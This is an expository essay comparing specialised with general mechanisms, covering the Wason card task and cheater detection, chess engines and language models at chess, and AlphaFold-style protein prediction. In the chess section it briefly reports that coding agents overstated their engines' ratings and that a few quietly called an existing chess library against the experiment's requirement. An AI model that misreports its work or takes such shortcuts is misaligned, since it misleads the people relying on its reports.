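The argument about too many possibilities is meant to show that a general mechanism fails the Minimal Requirement. Wheeler and Atkinson answer with the example of Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s that moved blocks between rooms. Its planner was based on the General Problem Solver, a program meant to solve any problem stated in the right form. Shakey's builders gave it information about its small world, and it worked, though very slowly. So a general mechanism can work if it has a limited stock of relevant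 knowledge.

To address the Darwinian Requirement, Wheeler and Atkinson compare Shakey with the later robots of Rodney Brooks and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Brooks built each robot from layers that each produced one kind of behaviour, such as exploring or avoiding obstacles. One robot collected empty drink cans from the laboratories, where people and furniture moved around. These robots were faster and more robust than Shakey, which Wheeler and Atkinson take as some evidence that specialised mechanisms would have outcompeted general ones. This evidence is weak because Brooks was working nearly twenty years later, with better computers and on different tasks.

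Selection can favour a design that does better than the available alternatives, even if it isn't the best possible one. Villena adds that a mind could have many specialised mechanisms and some general ones, rather than being made entirely of modules or being a single all-purpose device. Cosmides and Tooby themselves sometimes allow for this.

### Four cards

The best-known evidence for a specialised reasoning mechanism comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7. Which cards do you need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other"?

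The answer is D and 7, because only a D with a number other than 3 on the back would break the rule. Turning over the 3 is pointless, since the rule allows other letters to go with a 3. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. According to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, typically about 10% choose correctly.

Now suppose you work in a bar and have to enforce the rule "if a person is drinking beer, he must be over 20". The cards stand for four customers, and show "beer", "cola", "25 years old" and "16 years old". The rule has the same "if P, then Q" form, but most people see they have to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. According to *Reason and less*, correct answers typically rise from about 6% to about 80%.

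Everyday content doesn't reliably help, which is evidence against the explanation that people do better because they know about drinking ages and can remember or imagine someone breaking the rule. Cosmides (1989), in *The logic of social exchange*, reviewed the earlier experiments. All 16 that used rules requiring people to give something up or meet a requirement to receive a benefit found a large improvement, compared with only three of the 19 that used other everyday rules, such as which transport people take to which city.

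### Cassava root and tattoos

Cosmides tested the familiarity explanation by using rules that none of her participants could have met before, such as "If a man eats cassava root, he must have a tattoo on his face." She put this rule into two stories about an invented culture. In one story, cassava root was a rationed benefit that only tattooed men were entitled to. In the other, the rule merely described what people ate, perhaps because tattooed men lived where the root was available. She asked participants in both cases to look for violations.

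In two experiments, each with 24 Harvard students, 75% and 71% chose the correct cards when the rule was an unfamiliar social contract, meaning that people had to give something up or meet a requirement to receive a benefit. Only 21% and 25% did so when the rule was a description. Students also did better on the social contract than on a familiar rule about transport, for which 46% and 38% chose correctly.

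These results could still mean that social contracts help people to reason logically. Cosmides therefore reversed the rule to "if a man has a tattoo on his face, then he eats cassava root". To find literal violations of the reversed rule, one has to check the tattooed men and the men who are not eating the root. To find cheats, one still has to check the men who are eating it and the men without tattoos. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each pair of cards in her four experiments, two of which presented the contract as a law and two as a private exchange.

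| Social contract | Cards that reveal cheats | Logically correct cards |
|---|---|---|
| Original order, law | 75 | 75 |
| Original order, private exchange | 71 | 71 |
| Reversed order, law | 67 | 4 |
| Reversed order, private exchange | 75 | 0 |

Most people looked for cheats, whether or not this was the logical answer. Cosmides inferred that people have a specialised procedure for reasoning about exchange, which looks for anyone who has taken the benefit or has not given what was required in return. She argued that cooperation for mutual benefit could not have evolved among people who could not detect cheats, because cheats would have taken the benefits and given nothing back. In 1993, *Darwinian algorithms and the Wason selection task*, a study of 760 people in four experiments, replicated the main advantage of social contracts.

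The reversed rule is strong evidence that people were not simply applying textbook logic, but weaker evidence for a module. If a parent says "if you tidy your room, you get ice cream", a child who takes the ice cream without tidying has broken the agreement. The sentence does not literally mean this, but anyone who knows what such offers are for can work it out. Her participants may have reasoned the same way about cassava root.

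### The patient R.M.

In 2002 Valerie Stone, Cosmides and colleagues also tested whether reasoning about cheats is separate from other reasoning by studying R.M., a man with damage to areas on both sides of the brain involved in emotion and social judgement. They gave him selection tasks, some about social contracts and others about precautions, which are rules of the form "if you do something dangerous, you must take this safety measure". Healthy people found the two kinds about equally easy. R.M. got about 70% of the precaution problems right, much like anyone else, but only 39% of the social contract problems.

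R.M.'s results are hard to explain by a general difficulty with logic, or with rules about what people must do, because he could still reason about precautions, which involve both. But he was only one patient, and Stone and colleagues had no patient with the opposite problem, who could detect cheats but not missing precautions. The case for separate face recognition is stronger because C.K. had the opposite problem to people with face blindness. R.M.'s brain damage was also extensive, so he may have lost some broader social ability that detecting cheats depends on.

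*Detecting Cheaters without Thinking* adds evidence from healthy people. When they did another demanding task at the same time, they did no worse on the social contract problem, but they did worse on a selection task without a social contract. We would expect this of an automatic module. However, learned skills also become automatic with practice. A fluent reader, for example, can hardly help reading a word she sees.

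### Other explanations for the card results

Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed in 1985 that people learn general patterns of reasoning from experience, which they called pragmatic reasoning schemas. One is a permission schema, in which you must satisfy a certain condition before doing a certain thing. In one of their experiments, 61% of people chose the right cards for a rule stated in these abstract terms, compared with 19% for a rule about letters and numbers. The permission rule mentioned no particular benefit, so a procedure for detecting cheats seems unnecessary to explain this result.

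Cosmides replied that the comparison was unfair because the permission problem explained its rule twice and gave people a reason to check it, while the other problem did neither. She reported that further tests favoured her theory over a permission schema. R.M.'s results also count against Cheng and Holyoak's theory, since a single permission schema should have helped him equally with contracts and precautions. They could answer that people learn separate schemas for the two, but then the disagreement would be mostly about where the specialised mechanisms come from, which none of the card experiments tested.

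Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that the selection task mostly measures how people understand the rule. On their account, people choose the cards that seem relevant to what the speaker meant, without working through the logic. A rule about beer immediately makes people think of underage drinkers, while a rule about D and 3 makes them think only of a D with a 3. They used this idea to write purely descriptive problems, with no cheats to detect, and more than half of their participants solved them.

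Fiddick, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) replied that relevance alone could not explain all the results for contracts and precautions. They designed problems on which the theories made different predictions, and their results favoured the specialised mechanisms. They accepted that more general procedures may exist, but proposed that a specialised one takes precedence whenever a problem clearly fits it. A selector following this rule would use general procedures only for the remaining problems.

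Fodor objected in 2000 that the two versions of the task are different logical problems. With letters and numbers, people have to find out whether a rule is true, whereas in the bar they take the rule as given and have to find out who is breaking it. Philosophers call rules about what people must or may do deontic. *A cheater-detection module?* describes the same contrast, in which people usually fail with descriptive rules and succeed with deontic ones. If Fodor is right, the experiments never compared the same kind of reasoning across two topics.

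Cosmides's own results are a good reply to the simplest form of this objection, because they show that people don't do well on every deontic rule. One of her comparison problems was about a clerk who had to make sure that student documents with a certain letter rating carried a certain number code. The rule says what someone must do, and the question was who had broken it, yet only 12% to 33% of people solved the problem in the four experiments. The clerk's rule, unlike the bar's, has no obvious purpose, and people may need one to do well.

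Language models provide another reason for caution. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* includes the Wason task among its tests. Nobody designed these models to catch cheats, and they have no evolutionary history of cooperation. Since they learned from human writing, their answers may reflect the effects of a human module. Even so, they show that a system can reason better about some subjects than others without a built-in mechanism for those subjects.

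The experiments are good evidence that people treat exchange differently from arbitrary rules, and R.M.'s case makes it somewhat more likely that people use separate machinery for it. Neither shows that this machinery evolved for catching cheats. Even if it did, that would not show that reasoning about other problems works the same way.

### Problems that nobody has met before

Chiappe and MacDonald (2003), in *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, accept that modules are the best solution to stable, recurrent problems. But a module links a familiar kind of input to a suitable response, and a new problem has no established response. They argue that our ancestors met many new problems, because the climate of the last million years sometimes swung between cold steppe and warm forest within a century. Under those conditions, selection could favour the ability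 to solve unfamiliar problems.

They reply to the argument about standards of success by pointing to motives. Hunger gives a child a standard of success without specifying how to meet it. She can cry, copy her brother or make a plan to reach the biscuits, and she knows that a method has worked when she is no longer hungry. Motives also narrow her options, because she need only consider actions that might get her food. Evolution could therefore supply specialised goals and leave the means to a general mechanism.

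General processes often combine what more specialised ones provide. In one experiment that Chiappe and MacDonald describe, pigeons learned separately to push a box and to peck a model banana. When the banana was out of reach, pigeons that had learned both skills pushed the box under it and climbed up to peck. Those that had learned only one skill failed. Learning to read similarly requires people to connect vision with a language ability they already have.

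Chiappe and MacDonald identify the general mechanism in humans with working memory and the control of attention, which keep a goal in mind and suppress distractions. The multiple-demand network has a similar role. Chiappe and MacDonald also cite evidence that differences in general intelligence matter most early in learning a skill and fade with practice, as long as the task stays the same. A general process can thus find a solution that later becomes a fast routine.

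In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby distinguish dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from "improvisational" intelligence, which solves new ones. They think people may have acquired improvisational intelligence by combining many specialised modules with a system that keeps track of where each piece of information applies. This system lets people reason about what John believes, for example, without coming to believe it themselves. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that a system able to do this for beliefs on any subject is itself general.

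On his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson, the economist who compared AI services with firms, describes another way to build general ability from parts. He notes that single-celled organisms make many more enzymes than they need in any one environment. This takes a lot of resources, but it gives evolution many ways to produce a new chemical reaction from existing parts. Hanson suggests that the human brain similarly has an unusually large set of mental tools that it can connect in many ways.

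On Hanson's account, evolution and individual learning both search for useful combinations of tools, and culture searches much faster. Once people could copy one another reliably, they could pass on practices, including which tools to use together and when. A child who learns long multiplication gets a combination that took other people centuries to find. This explains how abilities could grow quickly without much change in the brain's parts, but the blog post offers an analogy rather than a test.

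The spare tools also use computing resources. Hanson guesses that if we could copy a human brain into a computer, we could remove 50% to 90% of it for many jobs before performance suffered too much. If so, a narrow version of a person could do one job as well with far less computing. He gives no calculation for these figures, but they fit the argument from finite resources.

### What counts as one problem

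Whether a mechanism is specialised can depend on how one describes the problem it solves. Wheeler and Atkinson discuss the crab's shell, which protects it from predators that use pincers and predators that crush. The shell is a general defence if these are two problems, but a specialised one if "being attacked" is a single problem. Wheeler and Atkinson see no principled way to choose between these descriptions. The same difficulty applies to detecting cheats, which could be a problem of its own or one example of detecting people who break rules.

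Their example also shows why a general solution can lose to a different specialist on each problem and still do better overall. Suppose a crab meets one predator that attacks with pincers and one that crushes. A shell gives it an 85% chance of surviving either attack. A special defence against pincers gives it a 95% chance against pincers but only 40% against crushing. The crab with the shell survives both attacks 72% of the time, and the crab with the special defence only 38%.

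A crab with two special defences, each 95% effective, would do better still, at 90%. Cosmides and Tooby favour this design, and it is the best one if the crab has the resources to grow both defences and uses the right one each time. But the crab might have no defence against a third predator with a new method of attack.

The evolutionary argument gives good reason to expect specialised mechanisms for problems that recur, keep the same structure and matter enough to justify a dedicated mechanism. Catching cheats may well be one of them, since people have exchanged favours for a very long time and a cheat always takes a benefit without giving what is owed in return. The argument does not show that specialised mechanisms outperform general reasoning on unfamiliar problems, for which there is often no specialised mechanism. Even for recurring problems, it does not rule out a general mechanism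 that starts with the relevant knowledge, because it relies mostly on comparing specialised mechanisms with a general one that starts with none.

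## Chess: engines, general learning methods and language models

A specialised chess player can be tested directly against a more general one by having them play and comparing their scores, whereas nobody can rerun human evolution with a different design of mind. Chess programs have played people, programs that taught themselves have played programs that experts wrote by hand, and language models now play too. Not all of these contests set a narrow system against a general one; the best known, AlphaZero against Stockfish, was between two narrow systems.

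### Deep Blue and Stockfish against people

In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Kasparov had won an earlier match in 1996. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, had 480 chips designed for the game and examined about 200 million positions a second.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how such programs work. Their example is Stockfish, a free engine that won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship, and they note that Deep Blue's design was very similar. Experts choose features of a position, such as the pieces each side has left, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The program gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

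$$v(s)=\boldsymbol{\phi}(s)\cdot\mathbf{w},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\phi}(s)$ is the list of features of position *s* and $\mathbf{w}$ the list of weights. It then searches through possible moves and replies, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of the work. If you already have a safe move, and one reply to another move would win your queen, the program can drop that other move without examining the remaining replies.

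Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale. A player with rating *R* who meets an opponent with rating *S* has an expected score of

$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{(S-R)/400}},$$

counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player who is 200 points weaker can expect 24% of the points. At 1,000 points weaker, the figure is 0.3%, or about one point in 317 games.

Tuổi Trẻ's *Carlsen không thắng ván nào tại vòng bảng* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen, the world's top player, a live rating of 2,801 in November 2026. According to a headline in Chessdom's *Kaggle AI Chess Exhibition Tournament LIVE*, Stockfish's rating has passed 3,700. Engines get their ratings mostly by playing other engines, so the two scales may not match. If they did, Carlsen could expect about one draw in every 90 games against Stockfish.

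The narrow system, then, easily beats the human generalist on best score, but their resources were far from equal. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a grandmaster searches hundreds of moves for each decision and a leading engine tens of millions. This fits LeCun's remark that people are terrible at chess because they can't search the tree of moves. It does not show that people lose because they are general, since professional players already spend most of their working lives on chess, and one who gave up everything else would still examine only a few hundred moves per decision.

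### How AlphaZero learns

DeepMind's AlphaZero does not use the experts' features and weights. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that takes a position and gives two outputs. The first is a probability for each legal move, **p**, indicating how promising the move looks, and the second is a number *v* between −1 and 1, estimating the result of the game.

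AlphaZero uses the network to guide a search. It runs many simulations from the current position, each following one line of play. At every step it favours moves that the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried. Suppose the network gives 50% to capturing a knight and 10% to a quiet pawn move. Once the search finds that the capture loses a rook four moves later, it favours other moves, and perhaps 700 of 800 simulations try the pawn move. The share of simulations that try each move becomes its new probability. These new probabilities, **π**, are usually better than the network's own.

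AlphaZero plays both sides of each game in this way. When the game ends, with result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network's connection strengths *θ* to reduce

$$(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is large when the predicted result was wrong. If *v* was 0.4 and the player lost, it is 1.96. The middle term is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, so after training the network will rate the pawn move much higher before any search. The last term discourages very large connection strengths. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

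The first games were random. Training for chess took nine hours, with 5,000 of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs, chips designed for neural networks) generating games. One chip would have needed about five years. *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) gives a total of about 44 million games, whereas someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000.

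### The matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind published two matches, under quite different conditions.

| | Published in 2017 | Published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44 |
| Stockfish's memory for positions already searched | 1 GB | 32 GB |
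| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57.45% |
| Rating gap implied by that share | 100 | 52 |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original programmers, called the results of the 2017 match "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta copied to a chess forum (*Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*). He said that the match allowed a fixed minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't benefit from its code for deciding when to spend longer on a move. He also said that the version was a year old, ran with more threads than anyone had properly tested, and had far too little memory. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported similar complaints about the time limit.

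The 2018 match answered most of these objections. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish used the same settings as in its 2016 championship final, including tables of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, thought the new evidence seemed conclusive. AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings. The objections were still partly right, since the rating gap fell by about half. But AlphaZero had also changed between the matches, and 100 games is a small sample, so we can't say how much of the fall came from fairer conditions.

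The difference in hardware still complicates the comparison. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, while AlphaZero had 44 cores and four TPUs, which Stockfish cannot use. Silver and colleagues say that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for. This makes the match fair as a contest between complete systems, but it does not equalise computing power. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million, but AlphaZero did far more calculation per position.

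Matches with unequal time give some idea of AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish. AlphaZero won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Pete (2018), in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, reports that Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as long. If the TPUs multiplied AlphaZero's useful computing power by less than ten, it would have won with equal computing power too. There is no good common unit for comparing TPUs with Stockfish's processors, so we don't know whether this was the case.

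### A general method, three narrow systems

The same method produced a strong Go program and a shogi program that won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) concludes that AlphaZero was the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

DeepMind's announcement called AlphaZero "a single system". That is true of the method, but each game had its own trained copy, so the results don't show whether one network could learn all three games without playing some of them worse. The losing approach relied on knowledge written by hand, as the "bitter lesson" would predict. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that lesson and still defend narrow systems, so they can accept this result too.

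The Go match is a better test of what a more general method gives up. AlphaZero played AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program that used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing to get eight training positions from each one it played. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, because chess and shogi lack it, but still won 61% of the games after both programs had trained for 700,000 steps. DeepMind had also trained a version of AlphaGo Zero for 3.1 million steps, but the paper does not report a match against it.

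AlphaZero also had built-in assumptions that suit one game better than others. Its convolutional network fits Go well, since stones mostly affect their neighbours and the same patterns matter all over the board. It fits chess less well, because a queen can cross the board in one move and a pawn's options depend on its row. The network still learned chess in nine hours, so a poorly fitting inductive bias need not be a serious handicap when there are millions of games to learn from.

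### Stockfish gets a neural network

Stockfish's developers responded by borrowing the idea of a learned evaluation. In 2020 they added a small neural network to score positions, while keeping the engine's fast alpha-beta search. The network was of a type called NNUE (the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network"), which Yu Nasu had designed for shogi in 2018.

The network had to be fast on an ordinary processor. For each player, its input records which of about 41,000 conditions are true. Each condition is that a certain piece is on a certain square while that player's king is on another. At most 30 are true at once. Each condition has its own list of 256 numbers, and the first layer adds together the lists for the true conditions. When a knight moves to an empty square, one condition stops being true and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one list and adds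 another instead of recalculating the whole sum. It has to recalculate the sum only when a king moves.

In 2023 Stockfish's developers removed its handmade evaluation completely. They trained later networks on data from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source volunteer project that aimed to reproduce AlphaZero. Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship in 2019 and again in early 2020. Stockfish won the title back later that year, first with its old evaluation and then with the network, and held it for years.

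The championship runs Leela on graphics processors and Stockfish on ordinary ones, so the hardware again differs. But Stockfish, the winner, combined a way of evaluating positions learned by a general method with search code that people had spent many years tuning for chess. Like Deep Blue, it is a narrow system that only plays chess.

### Language models without an engine

Chatbots are general systems, and for a long time they played chess very badly. Saplin had early language models play 30 games each against a program that chose legal moves at random. None won a game, even though they could ask for a list of the legal moves. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), OpenAI's o3 was the only model tested that did better than the average chess.com user, whose rating is 611.

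In 2025, Kaggle, Google's platform for data science contests, held a knockout chess tournament for eight language models on its Game Arena, and o3 won. According to the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, the models had only text to work from, with no tools and nothing to check their moves. A knockout with so few games depends a lot on luck, so in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* Google promised a separate ranking based on many games between every pair of models. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Google's own Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led that ranking by February 2026.

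Those games mostly show which language model is best. An independent online ranking, chessbenchllm, also has the models play engines of known strength, which puts them on roughly the same scale as human players on the website Lichess. These are some of its figures from November 2026.

| Model | Released | Rating | Games | Illegal first attempts (% of moves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | 204 | 13.1 |
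| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1,643 | 118 | 0.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1,334 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high effort) | February 2026 | 2,178 | 18 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | September 2026 | 1,996 | 61 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 2,243 | 13 | 0.2 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2,130 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation. A strong club player has a rating around that level. The model's expected score against Carlsen is about 2% of the points. If Stockfish's rating of 3,700 were on the same scale, the model's expected score against it would be about one point in 8,000 games.

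The top ratings are still rough. After 13 games, the 95% interval for Gemini 4 Carbon runs from 2,038 to 2,449, so we can't tell whether it is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chessbenchllm methods page also predicts that the models would do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting a systematic weakness. Even so, the best rating in the table rose by some 500 to 800 points by early 2026, depending on whether we count from 2023 or from o3, and these uncertainties are far too small to explain that rise.

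Oddly, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an old model that only continues a text, outranks o3 and many later models that are much better at nearly everything else. Chess skill evidently doesn't rise automatically with general ability.

Illegal moves have become rare, but even a low error rate adds up over a game. A model with a 0.5% error rate per move has about an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game, if the errors are independent. For GPT-4 the chance was over 99%. The rules allow one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move loses the game.

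A test's count of illegal moves can also depend on how it records moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) counts a move as illegal if it breaks the rules of chess or if the program can't read it. Unreadable moves made up 14.4% of Claude Opus's answers and 0.07% of those from GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Some failures in such a test may therefore come from how the model wrote the move rather than which move it chose.

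### Training a language model on chess alone

The type of network behind chatbots can play strong chess. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a network of the same type as Llama, Meta's family of language models, trained only on chess. Its estimated rating is 2,630, better than about 90% of human grandmasters. The paper puts GPT-3.5 Turbo at around 1,750. So the design of the network is not what stopped general language models from playing well. Their training data seems to matter more, but OpenAI has not published how much chess its model trained on, so the comparison can't show whether the chess network is stronger because it trained only on chess or because it trained on more chess.

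Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on data from one field, is a less extreme form of specialisation. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on chess, and it came close to much larger reasoning models. The smaller size matters to anyone who has to pay for every move, but the specialised model did not achieve the best score.

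### Calling an engine

If a language model may use tools, however, it can match Stockfish by passing it each position and repeating its answer. Like any selector, it cannot beat the engine this way.

In October 2026, researchers at Princeton released Queen, a model in which a network from the chess engine Leela processes the board position and a small language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports ratings of 2,987 for the engine network, 2,697 for Queen and 514 for the language model alone, which lost all 32 of its games.

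Nearly all of Queen's strength therefore comes from its engine network, but Queen is rated 290 points lower and could expect to score only about 16% against it. Unlike an engine, Queen explains its moves in words. For a student, the explanations may matter more than the lost strength, especially as both ratings are far above what she needs from a teacher.

Human chess tournaments ban engines because they test what players can work out unaided. Someone who only wants a good move has no reason to care how it was found. For that purpose, a general system with an engine is the most useful chess player available, although the quality of its moves comes from the engine, which is a narrow program.

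### Writing an engine

A general system could instead write a specialist program. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build chess engines in 17 programming languages. Coding agents are language models that can write files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. The researchers gave them no chess knowledge or design advice. The agents produced 34 engines, including some in languages poorly suited to chess, such as the typesetting language TeX.

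The strongest engines, all written in mainstream languages that compile to fast machine code, reached Elo ratings of 1,900 to 2,100. A typical engine in a mainstream language took a few prompts and cost about $2 to $30. In the harder languages, an engine took 25 to 50 prompts, cost $60 to $480, and was hundreds or thousands of points weaker.

An engine rated 2,100 would score about one point in 10,000 games against Stockfish at 3,700, so the agents' engines are far weaker than the established specialist, but they are much stronger than the models that wrote them. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the models behind the agents, are rated about 1,150 and 1,170 on chessbenchllm when they choose the moves themselves, though Opus had played only five games. The rating scales differ somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap of 700 points or more. A model can write an engine that plays much better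 than it does because writing one requires knowledge of programming and of how engines work, and the computer does the searching.

The agents overestimated their engines' strength by between 200 and about 1,100 points because they ran too few test games, with too little time for each move. They used these estimates to decide when to stop improving an engine, so they tended to stop too early. A few engines also called an existing chess library instead of doing the chess calculations themselves. This shortcut would have been sensible for most customers, but the experiment required the agents to build a specialist, not borrow one.

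These programs were in the style of the older Stockfish. The agents in the study ran on models that have since been overtaken by newer ones. Training a network from scratch, as was done for AlphaZero, would take far more computing than $30 can buy. An agent could avoid most of that computing by using Leela's published data, but it would then be relying on existing work again.

If an agent wrote an engine that beat Stockfish, the general system would deserve the credit for making it, but a narrow program would still be playing the games. Agents already do well at producing engines quickly. A few dozen prompts are enough to get a decent one in an unusual language for which no engine exists. However, the strongest chess players are still narrow systems.

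### Why chess suits narrow systems

The rules of chess are short and never change. A program can therefore simulate the game perfectly, and what it learned last year is just as useful today.

A chess program can also generate unlimited practice games by playing itself. AlphaZero generated 44 million games this way, so its builders did not have to collect any. A general learner's broad knowledge is most valuable where data on the task are scarce and knowledge from other fields can compensate. Chess data are not scarce, and knowing French or chemistry doesn't improve play.

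The score is also exact, because every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a program can determine which without human help. AlphaZero's training depends on this, because the network can only learn to predict the result, *z*, if *z* is correct.

Finally, speed matters a great deal. *Learning to Play* puts the number of chess positions at about $10^{47}$, and a computer examining 60 million a second would need more than $10^{31}$ years to get through them. No computer could examine them all, but examining more positions generally improves the choice of move, and a narrow program can examine each one with very little computation. Stockfish's 2020 network needs about 17,000 multiplications to score a position, once it has updated the first layer. A language model that uses 100 billion connection strengths for each token needs about 100 billion multiplications to write one token, enough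 to score more than five million positions with Stockfish's network. The model may write thousands of tokens before choosing a move.

Programming contests also have exact scoring, but each one sets new problems, so nobody can practise the same problem 44 million times beforehand.

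## Protein folding: AlphaFold and less specialised designs

A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has to learn from structures that laboratories have worked out, and each can take months or years. Built-in knowledge should therefore help more here than in chess, where a program can play itself millions of times and the rules settle who won. DeepMind built a lot of knowledge about proteins into the design of AlphaFold 2, and Goldfeder and colleagues use AlphaFold as their main example of successful specialisation. Later programs left out different parts of that design, which gives some idea of how much each part helped.

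### The task and its scoring

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold receives the sequence as a string of letters and predicts the position of every atom except hydrogen. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that laboratories had found the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences.

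Every two years, a competition called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests such programs on structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, so competitors can't look up the answers. Its main score is the global distance test, or GDT. The scorers lay the prediction over the true structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids that are within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions, then within 2, 4 and 8. The GDT is the average of the four percentages. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 90% within 4 and 98% within 8, the GDT is 82.

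AlphaFold 2 entered the fourteenth competition, CASP14, in 2020. Its median GDT was 92.4, according to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*. Jumper and colleagues report that its median backbone error, leaving out the worst 5% of amino acids, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

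AlphaFold 2 first searches databases for related proteins, usually from other species, and lines up their sequences so that matching positions share a column. The alignment is useful because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, as *Starting at Go* explains. If the amino acid at position 12 is bulky and the one at position 80 is small in most species, but the reverse is true in a few, the two positions may well be neighbours that have to fit into the same space, even though they are far apart on the chain. The program also looks up the known structures of a few related proteins, if any exist.

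A network called the Evoformer then processes this information in 48 blocks. It keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for every pair of amino acids. The pair table has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C must be between 1 and 11 ångströms apart. The Evoformer therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, for every possible B. These "triangle updates" take a lot of computation, because a protein with 256 amino acids has about 65,000 ordered pairs but nearly 17 million ordered triples.

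Finally, the structure module converts the tables into a shape. It treats the amino acids as small rigid bodies, starts them all at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them. Its calculations give the same shape however the whole protein is rotated in space. The program then feeds its results back through the whole network several times to refine them.

The aligned sequences are specific to biology. The triangle updates would suit other problems about distances, but their designers chose them for this one. The structure module has the geometry of the protein backbone built in. Jumper and colleagues say this physical and geometric inductive bias lets the network learn "far more efficiently" from the limited number of known structures. But they did not build in everything they knew. For example, AlphaFold 2 places hydrogen bonds well without any rule for scoring them.

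### ESMFold: no aligned sequences

Meta's ESMFold replaces the database search with ESM-2, a language model for proteins. ESM-2 learned by filling in missing amino acids in more than 60 million sequences, much as a language model for text can learn by filling in missing words. ESMFold keeps a simplified Evoformer and a structure module like AlphaFold's, according to *Structural Modeling of Nanobodies*, and about 13 million of its training structures were AlphaFold predictions.

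ESMFold still relies on evolutionary information, but this is now stored in its language model, ESM-2. In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) studied how ESM-2 predicts structure and found that it had learned which short stretches of sequence tend to vary together. It had therefore learned some of what an alignment would show without being trained on alignments.

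ESMFold is 10 to 100 times faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate, according to *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*. *AlphaFold2 in biomedical research* says that ESMFold does worse on sequences that ESM-2 predicts poorly and on groups of proteins that bind together.

### AlphaFold 3: more kinds of molecule

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules such as drugs. Rules about amino acids don't apply to most of these, so its designers had a practical reason to remove those rules. They had also noticed that AlphaFold 2 lost only a little accuracy with a much simpler structure module, as Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*.

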